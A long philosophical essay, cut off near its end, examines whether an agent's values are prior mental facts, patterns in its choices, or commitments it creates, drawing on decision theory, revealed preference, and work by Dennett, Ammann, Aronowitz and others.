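# Whether an Agent's Values Are Fixed Preferences or Patterns in Its Choices over Time

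## What the question asks

People explain conduct by naming values, as when they say that a colleague stays late because she cares about her work. A value here is something that an agent cares about for its own sake and that guides many of the agent's choices. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what such explanations refer to. On the prior-fact view, a value is a fact about the agent that exists before the choices and explains them. On the pattern view, it is a regularity in the choices themselves. On the commitment view, the agent creates some values by choosing them, and these values then bear on later choices.

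A woman says she values being fit. She has resolved to run every evening, but most evenings she stays in. Does she value being fit?

On the prior-fact view, the question has an answer before she decides about tonight. Perhaps she values fitness but tiredness outweighs it at seven o'clock, or perhaps she never valued it and has misread herself. Her evenings at home are rather ambiguous evidence about which is true.

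On the pattern view, no further fact lies behind the choices, and to value fitness is to choose with a certain regularity. Someone who looks only at her evenings will probably conclude that she values comfort more. Someone who also counts that she takes the stairs, buys running shoes and keeps renewing the resolution may find a patchy regularity that still amounts to valuing fitness. Defenders of the view therefore have to explain which regularities count.

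On the commitment view, she may have made fitness one of her values by resolving, rather than just reporting a value she already had. If so, she fails to keep a commitment when she stays in, whereas a neighbour who never resolved anything could stay in without failing. Whether a resolution she breaks most nights can make fitness one of her values is a hard question for this view.

### Two meanings of "fixed"

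"Fixed" can mean that an agent's values exist before it makes choices or that they stay the same over time, and either can be true without the other.

A man's hunger at noon exists before he orders lunch and explains why he orders it, but by two o'clock it has gone. As part of its evidence that preferences change, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* notes that feeding varies with blood sugar, that sexual behaviour varies with hormones, and that people commonly outgrow their favourite childhood activities. These changes are compatible with the prior-fact view, since a short-lived want can still precede and explain the choice it prompts.

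In the opposite case, a woman vows at twenty to keep one day of rest each week and keeps it until she dies. If the commitment view is right about her, she did not value that day before the vow, but the value never changed afterwards. Some theorists hold that people's underlying preferences are stable and that apparent changes are superficial. Even if they are right, it does not follow that those preferences exist before the choices.

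The answer also depends on what is supposed to be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who wants to save for retirement but who, as each opportunity to save approaches, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. The woman who means to run may be in the same position, preferring the run at noon and the sofa at seven. That ranking reverses every day, but her concern for fitness, if she has one, may persist throughout.

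### Truth, knowledge and worth

The three views disagree about what makes it true that the woman values fitness. How she or anyone else could know that she values it and whether fitness is worth valuing are separate questions, but arguments about them often get mixed into the dispute.

An observer can learn about an agent's values by asking her or by watching what she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes two ways to treat her answers. The observer can count them as more behaviour, which a wish for privacy or status may influence, or as reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind, in which case false answers become difficult to explain. Someone who thinks an agent's values exist before her choices can agree that watching works better than asking. Even if people learn about values through choices, it does not follow that values consist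 in choices, just as a fever is not the thermometer reading that doctors use to detect it.

The philosopher Richard Arneson defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have if she deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. After such deliberation, the woman might care much less about fitness than she does now. That would be a reason to doubt that fitness deserves the importance she gives it, but it would not show that she doesn't value it now.

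### Preference, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists study how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on choice, and they work mostly with preferences. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option over another, such as going for a run tonight over watching a film. Valuing doesn't have to involve a comparison. A person can value fitness, for example, without ranking it against anything else.

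Theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete when, for any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. They are transitive when an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Both requirements have critics. The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers. He starts with C, trades it for B, then B for A, then A for C, and ends up with the computer he started with and three dollars less.

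A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists before the twentieth century largely took utility to be pleasure, and on that account a person prefers X because X yields more of it. Most decision theorists now hold that the preference comes first and the higher number records it. On this view, saying that the woman runs *because* running has more utility for her explains nothing unless someone gives an independent account of what the number measures.

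The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

(Causal and evidential decision theory differ over how to understand "given the act", but they agree when the act has no connection with the weather, as in the next example.) Suppose the woman ranks a run in dry weather first, an evening at home second, and a run in the rain last, and the chance of rain is 60 percent. The two sets of utilities below come from an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and they fit her case equally well.

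| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Run in dry weather | 10 | 8 |
| Evening in | 5 | 4 |
| Run in the rain | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of going out | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 |
| Expected utility of staying in | 5 | 4 |

Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order, but she does better to stay in with the first set and to go out with the second. So expected utility is meaningful only if the numbers also represent how far apart the outcomes are. One evening at home also reveals little about her preferences, since with the first set she stays in even though she ranks a dry run highest.

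### What the representation theorem shows

The distances come from preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits the method to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and later to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The woman compares a certain evening in with a gamble between her best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best one is adjusted until she is indifferent. With the first set of utilities, she is indifferent when the chance of a dry run is one half, and with the second set, when it is one third. The actual chance is 40 percent, so she prefers to stay in with the first set and to run with the second.

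In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist for any agent whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, she finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if she ranks B at least as high as A, mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both leaves that order unchanged. For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the ranking of gambles. For example, doubling utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and adding 3 gives 23, 13 and 3, which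 produce the same ranking.

The conditions are demanding, and many people violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais described the standard case in the 1950s. In one version, an organiser draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The risky option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last one. Many people take the safe option. The organiser then removes the $2,400 prize on those 66 tickets from both options, so the safe one pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the risky one pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people switch to the risky option. Because the removal changed both options in the same way, switching violates independence, and no utility function represents these people as maximising expected utility.

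The theorem does not show that the numbers describe anything in an agent, even one who meets all its conditions. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have objected that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility explains that if a theorist can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, with degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, the theorist can also represent her as failing to maximise it, with degrees of belief that break those laws. Any reason to prefer one description over the other has to come from outside the theorem.

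One can stipulate that having certain utilities is the same thing as having the corresponding preferences. This suits the pattern view, but its defenders must then explain why the expected utility description is more useful than its rivals. Zynda suggests instead that facts about the agent's degrees of belief hold independently of her preferences and narrow down the acceptable descriptions. This better suits those who believe in prior facts, though they need to say what those facts are.

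The theorem also concerns a single ranking at a single time. The woman could meet all four conditions at noon, when she ranks the run first, and again at seven, when she ranks the sofa first.

### Preferences read off from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, which would remove mental states from the theory. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what an agent chooses when other options are available. If an agent picks X from a menu that also contains Y, she reveals that X is at least as good as Y for her. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* applies this idea to shoppers. The menu is every basket of goods the shopper could have afforded at the day's prices, so a single purchase reveals that the chosen basket is at least as good for her as any of the others.

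Preferences inferred from choices can conflict. A shopper may buy basket X when she could have afforded Y and then, at next week's prices, buy Y when she could have afforded X. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out. If an agent chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y and not X from a menu containing both. Schenone (2023) explains in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that when the axiom holds, the revealed preferences are complete and transitive, and they rationalise the choices, meaning that the agent always takes an option that ranks highest among those available. When the axiom fails, either result can fail.

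Suppose a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is to go home. If the host offers tea or coffee on his next visit and he takes coffee, his choices satisfy the axiom, because choosing coffee does not rank going home above tea. But if the host instead offers tea or cocaine and the visitor leaves, he has chosen tea over home from the smaller menu and home over tea from the larger one, which breaks the axiom. Few people would call him irrational. He learned something about his host from the offer, so staying for tea was no longer the same option. An observer can make his choices consistent by describing the options more finely, but this requires some idea of what the visitor believes and cares about, which the record of his choices alone does not provide.

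The woman's evenings raise a similar difficulty. She mostly stays in and sometimes runs, from what looks like the same menu. An observer might count both options as acceptable to her. That satisfies the axiom and makes her indifferent between them, but it is odd for an indifferent person to make resolutions. The observer might instead treat wet and dry evenings as different menus, or conclude that her preferences change from night to night. The observer cannot tell from her choices alone which reading is correct.

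An economist can use revealed preference to measure preferences without accepting the pattern view. Economists have largely not adopted Samuelson's more radical aim of eliminating mental states. One reason for caution is that people have preferences over things they cannot choose between, such as winning and losing a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences allows that for agents without mental states, such as machines, plants and institutions, one can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice. For people, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains the choice and is distinct from it. Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh, however, both defended revealed preference theory in 2020, at least for empirical economics.

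## Values as facts that come before choice

The prior-fact view fits the way people explain one another's actions. When a friend says that the woman went running because she values fitness, he seems to mean that something true of her before the run helped cause it. If valuing fitness were just running often, he would be saying only that she ran because she often runs.

People can also be wrong about what they value. A doctor may believe for thirty years that he cares about his patients, then lose all interest in medicine when his father dies and realise that he had been working for his father's approval. People would naturally call this a discovery, which suggests that he had valued his father's approval all along, even though his choices during those thirty years were also consistent with caring about his patients.

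People also act against their values. A smoker who badly wants to stop may light a cigarette while wishing she wouldn't. An observer who infers her values from her choices can say that she cared more about the cigarette at that moment, but this leaves out the conflict she feels. On the view that values come before choice, she cared about her health throughout but gave in to a stronger craving.

These considerations suggest only that a value exists before the particular choice it explains. A vow also exists before the days on which a person keeps or breaks it, even though the person chose to make it. The prior-fact view further claims that values do not come from an earlier choice. Its defenders disagree about what kind of fact a value is.

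### Preferences as states of mind

Much of the detailed argument is about preferences rather than values. Mentalism is the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind, which economic theories describe more or less accurately. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses at length the philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition of preference. He holds that a person prefers x to y when she ranks x above y after thinking about everything she considers relevant to how much she values each. The values that go into this judgement come before it.

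In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for a "mindless economics" in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer treat two theories as equivalent if they predict the same choices. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence, which may consist only of choices, with its content, which can include the states of mind behind them.

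Their argument that preferences are real relies on a theory's ontological commitments, meaning whatever has to exist for the theory to be true. Particle physics, for example, was committed to the Higgs boson before anyone detected one. Scientists normally accept that such things exist, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. The best economic theories of decision making all include something that plays the role of a preference, so economists who accept those theories should accept that preferences are real.

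This argument is only as strong as the theories it starts from. An economist who treats expected utility as a convenient fiction, perhaps because so many people violate the independence axiom, has a separate reason to doubt it. Dietrich and List can answer that a theory may simplify a state of mind as a geologist's model simplifies a volcano. But then the argument supports the existence of something roughly like a preference, and leaves open how much of the theory's structure is in the agent.

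They also have a more concrete argument, based on an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are available, he takes the small one. Like the visitor who leaves when his host offers cocaine, he breaks the weak axiom. He may be following a norm of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or acting on preferences about taking a particular apple in particular company. Each of these explanations can fit the same choices.

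Dietrich and List argue that, despite the tie, there is still a fact about which explanation is correct. The explanations attribute different mental processes to the guest, so they predict different answers if he reports honestly on his reasons. They may also predict different choices in new situations. For instance, a guest who only wants approval might take the large apple if he were alone in the kitchen. Dietrich and List do accept that some questions have no answer. Most economists think it meaningless to ask whether one outcome has twice the utility of another for an agent, since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. A mentalist therefore has to argue case by case that a difference between two descriptions reflects a difference in the agent.

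Dietrich and List face a harder problem because of their account of mental states. They lean towards functionalism, the view that a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays, in this case motivating action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. If so, this kind of mentalist claims little that a careful defender of the pattern view would deny.

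Dietrich and List can instead make the weaker claim that playing the role is a sign of a preference and may not be all there is to having one. They say this is enough for their purposes. A disposition can also exist before anything triggers it, as sugar is soluble before it touches water. So even if the objection succeeds, the guest's preference may precede his choice, although it would be less of a separate cause than mentalists usually suppose.

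### Stable tastes and changing prices

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a much stronger claim, that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They worried that economists could explain any behaviour after the fact by citing a change in taste, so they proposed looking for changes in prices, incomes and skills instead.

Music looks like a counterexample, because people who listen to a lot of it tend to want more. Stigler and Becker replied that a listener does not ultimately want hours of music. She wants music appreciation, which she produces for herself out of time and skill:

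M = f(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her skill as a listener, which grows with past listening. As S rises, she needs less time to gain each unit of appreciation.

Suppose an hour of her time is worth $12. As a novice, she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour's listening, so a unit costs $12. After some years she gets four units from an hour, and a unit costs $3. If she used to want two units a week and at the lower price wants twelve, her listening rises from two hours to three. If she wants only six, she listens for an hour and a half, and gets more appreciation in less time. In either case, her ranking of music appreciation against other things can stay the same throughout. (A young listener also has an extra reason to listen, since each hour makes later hours more productive.)

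This is probably the strongest version of the claim that values are fixed, and it explains some cases well. The woman may hate her first runs and enjoy her fiftieth because she is fitter, while caring about enjoyment and health as much as she always did. But nobody observes units of music appreciation directly, and it is unclear what makes it true that a person who had never heard music already ranked appreciating it where she ranks it now.

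Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, raises a similar objection to the general strategy of explaining changes in "shallow" values by fixed "fundamental" ones. She accepts that this sometimes works. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when she learns that it is empty, though she still likes chocolate just as much. But a theorist can always add a deeper value to explain a change in a shallower one. If Garry comes to love poetry, the theorist can say that he always valued pleasure and has found a new source of it. That doesn't let us predict whether he will also come to like jazz, or explain why. Stigler and Becker's account is less empty, since it links listening to skill and the cost of time, but the same objection applies wherever nobody can measure the skill separately from the behaviour it explains.

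### Whether changing values are a problem

Ammann herself thinks values are malleable. People replace old values, add new ones and refine the ones they have. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently, since otherwise it might be the unfolding of a value that was there from the start. In her example, a child who finds all violence atrocious could grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who supports the state's monopoly on force because it keeps the peace.

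A defender of fixed values can reply that the child already has one of these adult values in latent form and that we don't know which. Ammann answers that this assumes something unobservable and predicts nothing. If the outcome depends on what the child later experiences, the early aversion to violence does not determine the adult value.

She also argues from the limits of human minds. People are not born with a complete picture of everything they might encounter, so they sometimes face situations they have never considered. On her view, they can evaluate a truly new situation only by changing their values. She also cites the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul describes experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change people in ways they could not have foreseen. Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value they only partly grasp, such as someone trying to learn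 to appreciate fine cooking.

All of this counts against Stigler and Becker, but much less against the general view that values are facts that come before choice. The child's aversion to violence can explain what the child does at age six even if it changes later, just as hunger can explain why someone eats lunch even though it is gone by two o'clock.

The argument from new situations also proves less than Ammann claims. A value can be general enough to cover cases its owner has never imagined. Someone who cares about animal suffering does not need a new value to care about a newly discovered species. But some extensions could reasonably go either way. Ammann describes a woman, Clara, who first takes honesty to mean never saying what she knows to be false and later decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. She could have refined it differently, for example by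 coming to care about whether people are honest willingly or only from duty. If nothing in her earlier outlook favoured one refinement over the other, no prior fact settled which she would adopt, and defenders of the commitment view can say that she settled it herself.

### What a person would want under better conditions

The philosopher David Lewis offered a different account in 1989, in which to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who hates his desire for a drug desires the drug without valuing it. Lewis then defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. To know whether a quiet life is a value, for example, we should imagine living one as vividly and completely as we can.

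The first part of the account, the desire to desire, is a person's present state. It can precede her choices and conflict with them, so it suits the prior-fact view. The woman who stays in may desire the sofa while wanting to desire the run. The second part, the appeal to ideal conditions, concerns what is worth valuing, at least for people like us. On this account, we can be wrong about that even when we know our own desires.

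That second part faces a difficulty that troubles even philosophers who are drawn to accounts of this kind. There are many ways to improve a person's understanding, and they may not lead to the same place. Someone who spends a year in a monastery and then a year on a trading floor may end up with different values from someone who does the same things in reverse. Giving a person all relevant information may turn her into a being so unlike her that it is unclear why its wishes should count as hers. (Lewis's condition is milder, since it asks only for vivid imagination, but the order in which she imagines things may still matter.)

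Defenders could let the person's own attitudes decide which way of reflecting is right. But her attitudes about how to reflect may conflict as much as her other attitudes do, and she may be mistaken about them too. If defenders appeal instead to the attitudes she would have after reflecting properly, they must already know what proper reflection is. Requiring her to approve of the process afterwards doesn't help, because a victim of successful brainwashing also approves of it. Some conclude that a hypothetical self has authority over a person only if she grants it, and that she must therefore create part of who she is by choosing.

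One reply is that the different routes may converge, though nobody has shown that they do. Another is to accept some vagueness. Some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. Similarly, it may be clear that the woman would not want to spend her life counting blades of grass, on any reasonable way of thinking it over, even if it is unclear whether she would choose medicine or music. This seems right, but it concedes that there is sometimes no fact about what she would want. As with Arneson's ideally considered preferences, the concession concerns what is worth valuing, not what she values now.

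Robust realists about value avoid the problem of choosing a procedure because they hold that what is worth valuing does not depend on any agent's attitudes, actual or ideal. On their view, a good way of reflecting is one that tends to find the truth about what is worth valuing. Realists can draw support from the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony on a future Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on any other day. His preferences may be consistent, yet he seems to be making a mistake.

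Realists have to explain how people learn about such facts and why the facts should move anyone to act. Even if they can, we can't tell from their theory what a particular person values. If realism is true, the doctor and the runner can be right or wrong about what is valuable, but this is compatible with all three views of what it is to have a value.

### The inner rational agent

Behavioral economists have found that choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Neither figure is clearly what the mug was really worth to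 them.

A common response is to treat the influence of such details as error. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, ask what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls the attempt to correct preferences for mistakes "preference purification". It assumes that people already have true preferences, which removing the errors would reveal.

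Infante and colleagues test this with an imaginary cafeteria. Joe, an ordinary man, chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that his intelligence, memory, information and self-control are perfect. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose this still doesn't settle which is better. He then has no preference between them in Hausman's sense, but he feels the same pull as Joe towards the item at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. So his choices may depend on the display just as Joe's do.

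If a truly rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and that ranking was never hidden in Joe. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent" whose reasoning always produces complete and stable preferences. They describe this agent as trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its reasoning. Nobody has given a psychological explanation of how the inner agent reasons.

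Some economists reply that people discover their underlying preferences through experience and feedback. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, finds the evidence mixed: some anomalies fade as people gain experience, and others persist. He describes an experiment in which people heard an unpleasant noise and then considered whether they would hear it again for a sum taken from the first three digits of their social security number. When they later named the least they would accept to hear more of the noise, those with numbers above the median asked for 60 percent more than the rest. They had already heard the noise, so inexperience does not convincingly explain the difference.

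Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers a different defence based on the distinction between procedural and structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that the structural notion makes sense of purified preferences without an inner agent. This avoids the odd psychology, but requiring coherence does not by itself identify Joe's true preference, because he could become coherent by always ranking the cake first or by always ranking the fruit first.

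The prior-fact view seems stronger without the assumption that every pair of options already has a ranking. Joe's liking for cake, his concern for his health and his tendency to notice what is in front of him can all exist before he reaches the counter, even if they don't settle which option he prefers. Infante and colleagues accept that some underlying preferences are fairly uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers would rather pay less, and to call it a mistake when they pay more. Their objection is therefore strong against complete hidden rankings but weak against the claim that people have values before they choose.

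### Where in a mind a value would be

If values are facts about a mind, we can ask which facts they are. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, explores this question using the example of Masha, a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept its laws. She later became an atheist and rejected them. Her speech, feelings and choices are now secular, but she still separates the Sabbath from the rest of the week, counts days from sunset, and asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when planning lunch.

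Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her religious life, in addition to valuing a secular one. The more obvious explanation is that she has only kept some old habits of thought. Aronowitz's argument uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Psychologists also use these methods to model human decisions. On a simple theory of this kind, a person's values lie in what she finds rewarding. But before she can compare options, she has to divide the possibilities into a manageable number. Aronowitz calls this division a state space, and it affects what people do. Someone who chooses dinner by asking "meat or dairy?" may end up with a different meal from someone who asks "spicy or not?"

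A state space might simply reflect a person's values without being part of them. To make this precise, Aronowitz describes a machine whose designer wants it to escape from hedge mazes quickly. The designer can score each way of representing the maze:

value of a representation = expected utility of acting on the best plan made with it − cost of using it

The machine's goal determines which representation scores best, so its way of dividing up the maze adds nothing to its goal. Human state spaces seem to come from language, culture and personal history as well as goals. In one study that Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion. Masha's categories come from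 values she used to hold and couldn't be predicted from her present values. Aronowitz concludes that such divisions are part of how people value things and that Masha is ambivalent.

The two theories differ on what Masha should do about the mismatch. On the simple theory, her outlook is out of date and she should revise it. On Aronowitz's theory, she could also resolve the conflict by caring about the old distinctions again. Aronowitz compares this to the case of Zaid, who has no interest in birds but picks up his brother's habit of planning with birds in mind. She thinks the habit gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she is unsure whether this verdict is intuitive.

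The evidence for this account is still thin. Aronowitz found no experiments on whether people's past values survive in the way they divide up possibilities, and she infers that they do from how slowly memories often update. A way of dividing up possibilities can also carry information about a value without being part of that value. A retired teacher may go on dividing the year into school terms without caring about school. It would help to know whether Masha feels any reluctance when meat and dairy end up on the same plate, or whether she stops thinking about the combination as soon as doing so becomes inconvenient.

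Either answer is compatible with the prior-fact view, because Masha's categories, feelings and convictions all exist before she decides on lunch. But if Aronowitz is right, defenders of the view have to give up the idea that a value sits in one place in the mind, where an ideal observer could read it off. Masha's ambivalence would itself be the fact about what she values. To tell whether "meat or dairy?" expresses a concern or only a habit, an observer would have to see what role the question plays across a great many of her meals.

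## Values as patterns in what an agent chooses

On the pattern view, an observer who had followed Masha through enough meals and listened to her talk about them would have nothing left to learn about what she values, because her values are the pattern the observer has seen.

This view can explain more cases than its critics sometimes allow. The doctor who worked for his father's approval was wrong about what he valued, but this is compatible with values being patterns in choices, because people are often wrong about their own habits too, such as how much they interrupt others. The pattern in his conduct includes what he did after his father died, and what he would have done had his father died ten years earlier. The smoker's conflict also shows in what she does. She throws away half a packet, buys nicotine patches and asks her friends not to give her cigarettes.

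Explaining a series of choices by a pattern is informative. Someone who says that a glass broke because it was fragile means roughly that it was the sort of thing that breaks when struck, and a listener who learns this will pack the other glasses more carefully.

### Predicting choices without describing minds

Samuelson's programme gives some idea of how much an observer can work out from choices alone. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on six packets of tea at $1 each and two packets of coffee at $2 each. The price of tea then rises to $2. Her old basket now costs $16, and someone gives her the extra $6 so that she can still afford it. How much tea will she buy?

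If she spends the $16 on seven packets of tea and one of coffee, she takes a basket that would have cost only $9 at the old prices, when she chose the other one. That breaks the weak axiom, and so would any other basket that costs $16 and has more than six packets of tea. A shopper who spends all her money and keeps to the axiom therefore buys six packets or fewer. In general, if prices change from p to p′ and her income changes just enough to keep the old basket x affordable, her new basket x′ satisfies

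(p′ − p) · (x′ − x) ≤ 0

The dot means multiplying each price change by the change in the quantity bought and adding up the results. If only the price of tea has risen, she cannot buy more of it. Earlier economists had explained this by assuming that each additional packet gives less pleasure than the last, but Samuelson needed to assume only that her choices are consistent.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended this way of working against economists who wanted to test theories of choice with evidence about the brain. Their best argument, as Econlib (2006) summarises it, is that if two fields study entirely different things, a result in one cannot contradict a result in the other. A brain scan might show that the shopper feels no pleasure at the thought of tea, but the theory is not about pleasure, so its prediction about her shopping could still be right.

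Econlib accepts the principle but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to defining economics as separate from psychology. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists don't keep the two apart in practice. He claims that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure.

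Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, their argument doesn't establish the pattern view. They hold that psychological evidence doesn't bear on the economist's preferences because economists and psychologists study different subjects. A psychologist can reply that, for the same reason, the economist's argument doesn't bear on what people care about, which is her subject, so the pattern view still needs an argument about values.

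### What makes a pattern real

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied much of that argument. He held that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do, and that such patterns can be real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so a viewer sees five black squares. A computer then prints six versions of the picture, adding noise at rates from 1 to 50 percent.

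Sending any of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. When the noise is light, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for drawing the squares and then correct the mistakes. On Dennett's account, a picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Information theory gives the saving. If a fraction e of the dots is wrong, and the errors are random, the corrections take about 900 × H(e) bits, where

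H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

The corrections take about 73 bits at 1 percent noise, 422 at 10 percent, 730 at 25 percent, and the full 900 at 50 percent, by which point the squares have vanished.

The same calculation applies to the woman who means to run. Suppose she runs on 55 evenings of the year. Listing what she does each evening takes 365 bits. An observer who predicts that she will always stay in is wrong 15 percent of the time, and the corrections take about 223 bits. Another observer, who predicts that she will run on dry Tuesdays and Saturdays, is wrong 10 percent of the time and needs about 171 bits for corrections. The more detailed rule gives a shorter total description if stating it takes fewer than 52 extra bits. So someone who breaks her resolution most nights can still show a real pattern of running.

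But plenty of real patterns are not values. The woman may snore every night, or always turn left at her front gate. Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as an agent and asking what it would be sensible for it to do, given what it believes and wants. When the road floods, the woman runs in the park, and when she hurts her ankle, she swims. These movements have little in common except that each keeps her fit. An observer who describes only her movements needs a separate rule for each, while one who supposes she values fitness can predict them all, including some neither observer has seen. This is a strong case for the pattern view because it explains why people talk about values at all.

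Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Engineers use a ladder's centre of gravity to work out whether it will topple, even though nobody could find that point by taking the ladder apart. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He called his view of beliefs a mild and intermediate sort of realism.

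Some critics find it too mild. One can divide any body of data into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, and a few philosophers conclude that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Others have tried to tighten the test. Martínez, a philosopher at the University of Barcelona, and a colleague derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces one thing when given another.

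### Preferences that come after decisions

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that a person's values are patterns in their decisions and so don't produce those decisions. He starts from the point that people are embedded agents, meaning that they are part of the world they act in. Some process in a person leads to each decision, and Worley suspects that it runs largely on valence, roughly how good or bad things feel. In his view, preferences are statistical regularities in the resulting decisions. A man's preference for tea might consist in his ordering it eight times in ten, and his values are more abstract regularities of the same kind. Although these regularities result from his decisions, they help an observer predict later ones.

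In support of this, Worley notes that all animals make decisions, however little they know about themselves. He also thinks theorists who use the usual model expect too much of preferences, because they want them both to describe what people actually do and to obey the rules of rational choice. On his model, a person who wants more consistent preferences has to change the process that makes her decisions, and her preferences will change as a result.

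Worley allows one exception. A preference can affect a decision, but only because the person has noticed the regularity in their own conduct and takes it into account. For example, a man who has realised that he nearly always orders tea may order it today because he thinks of himself as a tea drinker.

A commenter on the proposal questioned whether "after" is the right word. The movement of charge in a computer is the reason it plays a video game, but the two are the same events described at different levels, so neither comes first. If preferences and the decision process are related in this way, neither causes the other, and putting them in order is misleading. Worley's ordering also makes it hard to say what someone values early in life. A woman who took up running last week has made few relevant decisions, yet she may already value fitness. Worley could answer that the regularity covers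 decisions the woman is disposed to make, but her dispositions exist before she makes those decisions.

Someone who believes in prior facts can go further and say that by a person's values he always meant the process behind her decisions. Worley admits that he could perhaps be persuaded to call this process "preferences", although he thinks the name causes confusion. The disagreement is therefore partly about words and partly about what the process is like. If something in the woman responds to fitness as such, and would keep doing so if her other concerns changed, she has a value that can explain her choices. But if her decisions come from a mix of moods and cues in which nothing corresponds to fitness, saying that she values fitness can only describe the overall result.

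### Fitting a curve to one's acts

Anyone who looks for values in a person's choices has to decide which choices fit the pattern and which are slips. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, treats this as a problem of fitting a curve to data. He asks how people should extend their values to situations very unlike any they have faced, such as the distant future. Their data include what they have done, what they feel they would do in imagined cases, which outcomes appeal to them, and which general patterns they approve of. They can also use the acts and intuitions of the people around them.

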